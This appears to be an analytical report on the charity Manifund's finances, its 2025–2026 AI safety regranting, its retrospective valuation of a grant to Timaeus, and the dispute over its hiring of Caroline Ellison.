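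The $157,508 held for others is left over from the first certificate trial, in which investors could keep their winnings as cash. Balances under the newer arrangement are gifts that the charity owns, so its $1.68 million of net assets probably includes money that donors had not yet assigned to a project. The return lists all $1.68 million as donor-restricted, which may just be a bookkeeping shortcut, because fee income would normally be unrestricted. If the classification is accurate, the charity had no reserve of its own for a bad year. A shortage of unrestricted money caused the International Humanities Center to collapse in 2012.

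There are other signs of loose bookkeeping. The return reports $97,133 in pay for officers and directors but lists zero next to each name. The $102,905 held for others at the end of 2023 also appears as that year's "other revenue", although money owed to someone else is not normally income. These look more like reporting errors than missing money, but no outside accountant had audited or reviewed the accounts.

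The charity was cheap to run. Apart from grants, it spent $289,465 in 2024, including $161,574 on The Curve, an AI conference that brought in more than it cost. The remaining $128,000 or so was about 4% of the grants, so a 5% fee would have covered it. But the charity spent only $117,941 on salaries, which is very little for a San Francisco team with more than one full-time worker. A sponsor paying ordinary salaries would probably have to charge more.

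### The 2025 regranting round

Manifund continued its own regranting while paying out other funders' grants. In 2024 it planned to divide about $1.6 million among six regrantors, including Evan Hubinger, Adam Gleave and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also been regrantors in the first year. For 2025, Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million when it announced the first ten regrantors, who included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Each would have at least $100,000. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* (2026), an automated reference page, lists 13 regrantors with budgets of $1.745 million, but the site gives the same number for 2024, so the years may be mixed up.

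In the first year, busy regrantors had left much of their money unspent until December, so Manifund now looked for people who could spend at least five hours a month finding projects and writing up grants. It also mostly avoided people who already had easy access to a funder's money, since their grants might have happened anyway. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview, which advises large donors. Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, and O'Gara could use the Manifund budget for smaller ones or for projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

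Regrantors were meant to make early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. At its fastest, Manifund could get money for an urgent project into the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. A bank problem could add a month, as it had with the ACX payments.

The biggest grants were well above that range. According to Manifund's figures for 2025, five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Nanda, who had asked the group to apply, gave $200,000 of it. Manifund wanted regrantors to actively seek out projects in this way, but larger funders could also have made a grant of that size.

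Several of the new regrantors came from organisations that Manifund had funded. For example, the charity's returns show about $345,000 for Apollo in 2023 and 2024, paid through the research group Rethink Priorities, before Hobbhahn became a regrantor. Manifund saw this as a strength because it already knew these people's work. Choosing them also kept decisions about future grants within a fairly small network, which critics had objected to in 2023.

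Manifund asked large donors to pay 5% on top of their gift, so someone who wanted to give projects $50,000 would pay $52,500. In return, its staff would discuss the donor's aims and handle the grants. Donors could choose their own regrantors, add to the budget of someone they trusted, or leave the choice to Manifund.

In February 2025 Manifund also opened Mox, a co-working and events space in San Francisco. *The Fox Says* (2026), Manifund's newsletter, puts Mox's spending at roughly $1.2 million a year and lists $500,000 of grant funding under Manifund's name. Mox earned $600,000 from members, offices and events in its first year. If the charity pays Mox's costs, they are about four times what it spent on everything except grants in 2024, and the rent is due whether or not donations arrive.

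Manifund's reporting on 2024 and 2025 is more scattered than its 2023 review, which gave totals for each cause and a score for each programme. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) discusses selected grants, including some that had not been good fits. In the September 2025 newsletter, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch complained that people in AI safety rarely measured what their money achieved. He began with YouTube channels, whose audiences and costs were the easiest to measure, and compared their quality-adjusted viewing minutes per dollar.

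## 2026: donors' own grant budgets, early grants valued in retrospect, and a disputed appointment

In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund wanted at least as much for 2026 and hoped for $5 million, enough to start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 more people on $50,000 each. It also offered for the first time to let anyone with at least $50,000 to donate become a regrantor with their own money.

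### Regrantors who supply the money themselves

Manifund mainly adds fiscal sponsorship to an ordinary DAF, for recipients without charitable status. Manifund thinks many of the best grants go to such recipients, for example to cover travel or a career change. It also gives self-funded regrantors a supply of proposals, a chat group and occasional dinners with other grantmakers.

Regrantors can attract other funders by publishing their reasons for a grant. Neel Nanda gave $8,000 through Manifund toward Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research. Chen mentioned the project in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) then paid for the rest.

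Manifund particularly wanted employees of AI companies. In its 2026 appeal, it counted many of them among its best regrantors and said they had "taste, but not liquidity", presumably because much of their wealth was in shares they could not easily sell. That was changing, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

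According to the appeal, many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible for small budgets, since a researcher may know one or two promising people whom no foundation has met. It becomes less plausible as the budget grows and the researcher runs out of such people. Manifund offers no comparison of the two kinds of grant.

Jacob Davis criticises the wider practice in Jacobin, arguing that effective altruists increasingly spend charitable money on their own community, and that much technical safety research also improves AI companies' products. Self-funding makes these problems harder to guard against. In 2023, D supplied money and other people chose the projects, whereas a self-funded regrantor does both and may work for a company that will use the research. Manifund's light review is then the only independent judgement before the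 money goes out.

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, was the first to try the arrangement. Gao asked Chen for help with "the logistics of microgranting", sent a document and opened the programme to applicants the same day, seeking unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. By the time Manifund described the programme in its newsletter, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work. Manifund's usual 5% fee on the $100,000 total would be $5,000, or $500 for each grant's agreement and transfer.

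### Investments and loans

Self-funded regrantors can also put charitable money into companies. When a company needs six figures or more, Manifund prefers an investment or a loan to a grant, because it thinks founders spend invested or borrowed money more carefully. It gives three examples, all arranged by Jueyan Zhang, who runs the grant fund AISTOF: a $400,000 investment in EquiStamp, which tests AI models; a $350,000 investment in Seldon, which supports AI safety start-ups; and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch, a software research lab.

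If a company is sold or repays a loan, the proceeds normally return to the regrantor's Manifund account. The regrantor cannot keep the money but can spend it on another project, so one deductible gift may fund several projects in turn. If the company fails, less money is left for later grants. The three deals total $1.15 million. Manifund gives no share price, interest rate or repayment date for them, and gave none for its two loans in 2023.

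Lending is easiest to defend as charity when a useful organisation cannot borrow elsewhere. Ink & Switch welcomed its loan because the team could stop "constantly juggling cash-flow", but a bank loan might have done the same. EquiStamp's founder, Chris Canal, gave a stronger reason, which was that government loan policy and a co-founder's status had ruled out ordinary finance. A commenter on Manifund who had called Canal's funding a "disguised loan" apologised after learning this. This is Canal's own account, but a charity should record such reasons before it invests.

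Manifund also encourages donors to buy specific pieces of work, such as three long essays from the magazine The New Critic under a $10,000 agreement. Chen has gone further with Surplus, an incubator for software start-ups organised by Manifund and Mox. He raised $1.5 million for its first three-month programme, due to begin in San Francisco in late July. He expected AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation to bring a lot of new money, and pointed out that charities can buy from companies as well as invest in them.

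### What the Timaeus grant was worth

Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is the grants it made in August 2023 to Timaeus, Jesse Hoogland's research group. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure develops inside AI models during training. Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave Timaeus a total of $143,000. Manifund now values those grants at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regranting.

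Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) derives the figure by treating Timaeus as a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives 53, and multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million.

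The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the base counts, the $143,000 is worth $5.15 million, slightly less than the whole regranting budget. But 20% may be too low, since Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

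The calculation also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, which makes its value rise in line with the money it raised. Each sale of new shares reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had sold 20% a year, an investor with 10% after 2023 would have had 8% after 2024, 6.4% after 2025 and about 5.1% after 2026. The 53-fold growth is in the value of the whole organisation, so after dilution the early investors would have had about 27 times their original investment.

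| Assumptions | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manifund's: 20% of $160 million | 53 | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the $108 million base | 36 | $5.15 million |
| 50% of $160 million | 133 | $19.1 million |
| 20% of $160 million, with 20% dilution a year | 27 | $3.9 million |
| 20% of the base, with 20% dilution a year | 18 | $2.6 million |

Even the lowest figure would be an excellent return for an investor, but nobody has received any of this money, and a grant is a poor measure of impact. A company's share price reflects what buyers expect it to earn, whereas the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving is prepared to spend on research that Resolution has mostly yet to do. Resolution plans to buy a lot of computing power and to pay staff well above the norm for charities. If it could do the same research for half the price, Timaeus would be half as successful by Manifund's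 method.

The grant is still some evidence of quality, because Coefficient Giving had already given Timaeus $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025 and so knew part of the team. (The $1.5 million is probably the $1,557,000 for operating expenses listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.) But the grant reflects one funder's judgement, and Resolution has no other funder yet. Grants in the field were also growing quickly, so a research group could attract far more money in 2026 than in 2023 without having become much better.

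It is also unclear how much of Timaeus's success is due to Manifund. According to Hoogland, Manifund's money was the first Timaeus received for research and let it start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". This suggests that Timaeus would probably have existed anyway, especially as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it three times as much that autumn. Manifund replies that a few months matter a great deal, citing AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. That is a reason to value the head start, but Manifund's calculation credits its regrantors with roughly a quarter of everything Timaeus later achieved, and the head start is worth much less than that.

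Manifund chose its examples because they had turned out well. It asked an AI assistant, Claude Cowork, to rank its past grants and put six of the top eight in the appeal, arguing that a few successes can prove a programme's worth when they produce most of its value. A start-up investor can reason this way because one real profit pays for many losses, but Manifund's profit is hypothetical and cannot offset grants that achieved little. In a field growing this fast, some of the 54 grants Manifund made in 2023 would probably have preceded a large success even if the regrantors had chosen fairly badly. A better test would follow all 54 and compare them with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from the same year. An outsider could attempt this, because Manifund publishes a dashboard of its regrants.

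### Smaller grants, and what Manifund contributed

Two much smaller grants are more convincing evidence. Neuronpedia's first funding was a $2,500 grant in July 2023, when it was still planned as a game. It later became a set of free tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study AI models, and four larger funders supported it.

In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long wanted a desk and access to AI models but was unsure whether to ask for them. The grant covered five weeks of research so that Long would not have to spend that time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In a final report on the grant, Long called it "absolutely clutch".

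The other successes in the appeal are less clearly due to Manifund. Apollo Research, for instance, received $335,000 from regrantors in late 2023, but other funders had already given it $2 million.

These cases are mainly evidence about choosing grants. Becker noticed that Long needed money, and Manifund had given Becker a budget. A self-funded regrantor supplies both the budget and the judgement, so Manifund mostly handles the legal work and the payment. If such a donor finds another project like Timaeus, the donor deserves most of the credit.

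Handling the payment has a separate value, which is easier to estimate. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax for every deductible dollar would save nothing by paying a researcher $50,000 directly. If the donor gave the same sum through Manifund, the researcher would get $47,500 and the donor would save $17,500 in tax. Another fiscal sponsor could offer the same deduction, but Manifund's advantage is that it pays quickly and accepts small grants, which mattered for both Long and Timaeus.

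One reader of the Timaeus post suggested a way to make the imaginary returns real. A small funder might give a project $50,000, and if a large funder later gave it $500,000, the project would repay the small funder $50,000 from that grant. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that a large funder will probably support. Repayment would reward them for finding those projects early.

### The appointment of Caroline Ellison

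The same reader addressed the post's writers as "Austin and Carol". Carol was Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud. FTX collapsed after it emerged that billions of dollars of its customers' money had secretly gone to Alameda, and Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy (Derschowitz, 2026, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*). She testified at the trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried (Sweet and Neumeister, 2023, *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s former hedge fund chief (and ex-girlfriend) Caroline Ellison*). She admitted misleading lenders and told the court about a balance sheet that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. She received a two-year sentence and left custody in January 2026.

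*Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced the appointment on September 11. Ellison had started a work trial on July 13 and a full-time job on August 10, and was working on the website, operations and customer support. Chen had invited her to Manifest, a forecasting festival, because he liked her writing, and she asked there about joining Manifund. Chen said he hired her because he felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, believed in redemption for someone who had admitted her crimes and served her sentence, and thought Manifund needed capable people with financial experience.

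For two months Ellison had published posts and helped users as "Carol". Eight days before the announcement, Carol N (2026) invited readers to apply for jobs at the two organisations in *Work at Manifund or Mox*. Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception" and acknowledged that it had compromised Manifund's transparency, but defended the decision. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement during a trial that might end in dismissal. That explains the four-week trial, but she then worked full time for another month before users learned who she was.

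As evidence of Ellison's value, Chen pointed to a tool Ellison had built to reconcile Manifund's records. It found several misregistered transactions "in the 5-6 figures". The discovery is to Ellison's credit, but it also shows that staff had been right to worry about the pooled account's records. Chen did not explain whose balances the errors affected, how long they had lasted, or whether any money had gone to the wrong recipient.

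Critics responded within hours. Cate Hall called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to damage other effective altruist organisations as well as Manifund. Another commenter, Electrace, thought most of Chen's reasons were personal and that building such a tool was the least one should expect of anyone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the post or considered anyone else. Chen described no other candidates in the announcement. The work trial tested whether Ellison could do the job, but not whether someone else could have done it without the same harm to Manifund's reputation.

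The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's events, responded that it would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at events, for the foreseeable future. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wrote that Ellison had not done the work to earn back trust and that Manifund had not shown it would protect the community's trust on her behalf. Toon called this a ban in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (2026), though CEA did not ask donors or grantees to stop using Manifund. Chen called CEA's actions "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. On September 12 he wrote on X that the affair "might be lights out for Manifund", though he hoped not.

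The timing was awkward because Manifund was employing someone who had admitted to the FTX fraud while it was fighting a legal claim on behalf of people the fraud had harmed. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reported that the FTX estate, which recovers money for FTX's creditors, sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000. The estate added Manifold for Charity to the suit in July 2025 and now demands at least $1,508,000.

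In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Austin Chen replied that the charity had already passed most of its $500,000 gift on to charitable projects and had offered to return the rest. He was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case, and seemed open to returning the full amount if the community would then accept Ellison working at Manifund.

The case could be serious for Manifund's finances. Chen estimated its assets at $6 million to $8 million, most of it assigned to donors' accounts or to projects such as the Frame Fellowship, a programme for people making videos about AI. Only about $400,000 was unrestricted, less than the $500,000 Manifund might have to repay. Mainly because of Mox's running costs, that money would last only three to six months. For comparison, Chen noted that Lightcone had returned about $1.7 million of the $4.2 million it received from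 the Future Fund and had perhaps $600,000 in legal costs. Manifund's costs would also be higher if it paid Chen, who has never taken a salary there.

Chen asked donors to judge Manifund by its record and pointed them to its public source code, grant data and finances page, and to Ellison's code changes and comments. These let outsiders inspect much more than most small charities allow. But public code does not show who can approve a transfer, or whether a second person must check it. The announcement does not mention a board vote, an outside audit or any limits on Ellison's access to money. Chen said he had been the only person behind Manifund before Ellison joined, and that the two now made up its full-time staff. With so few people, it is hard to separate making payments from checking them unless a director or an outside accountant does the checking.
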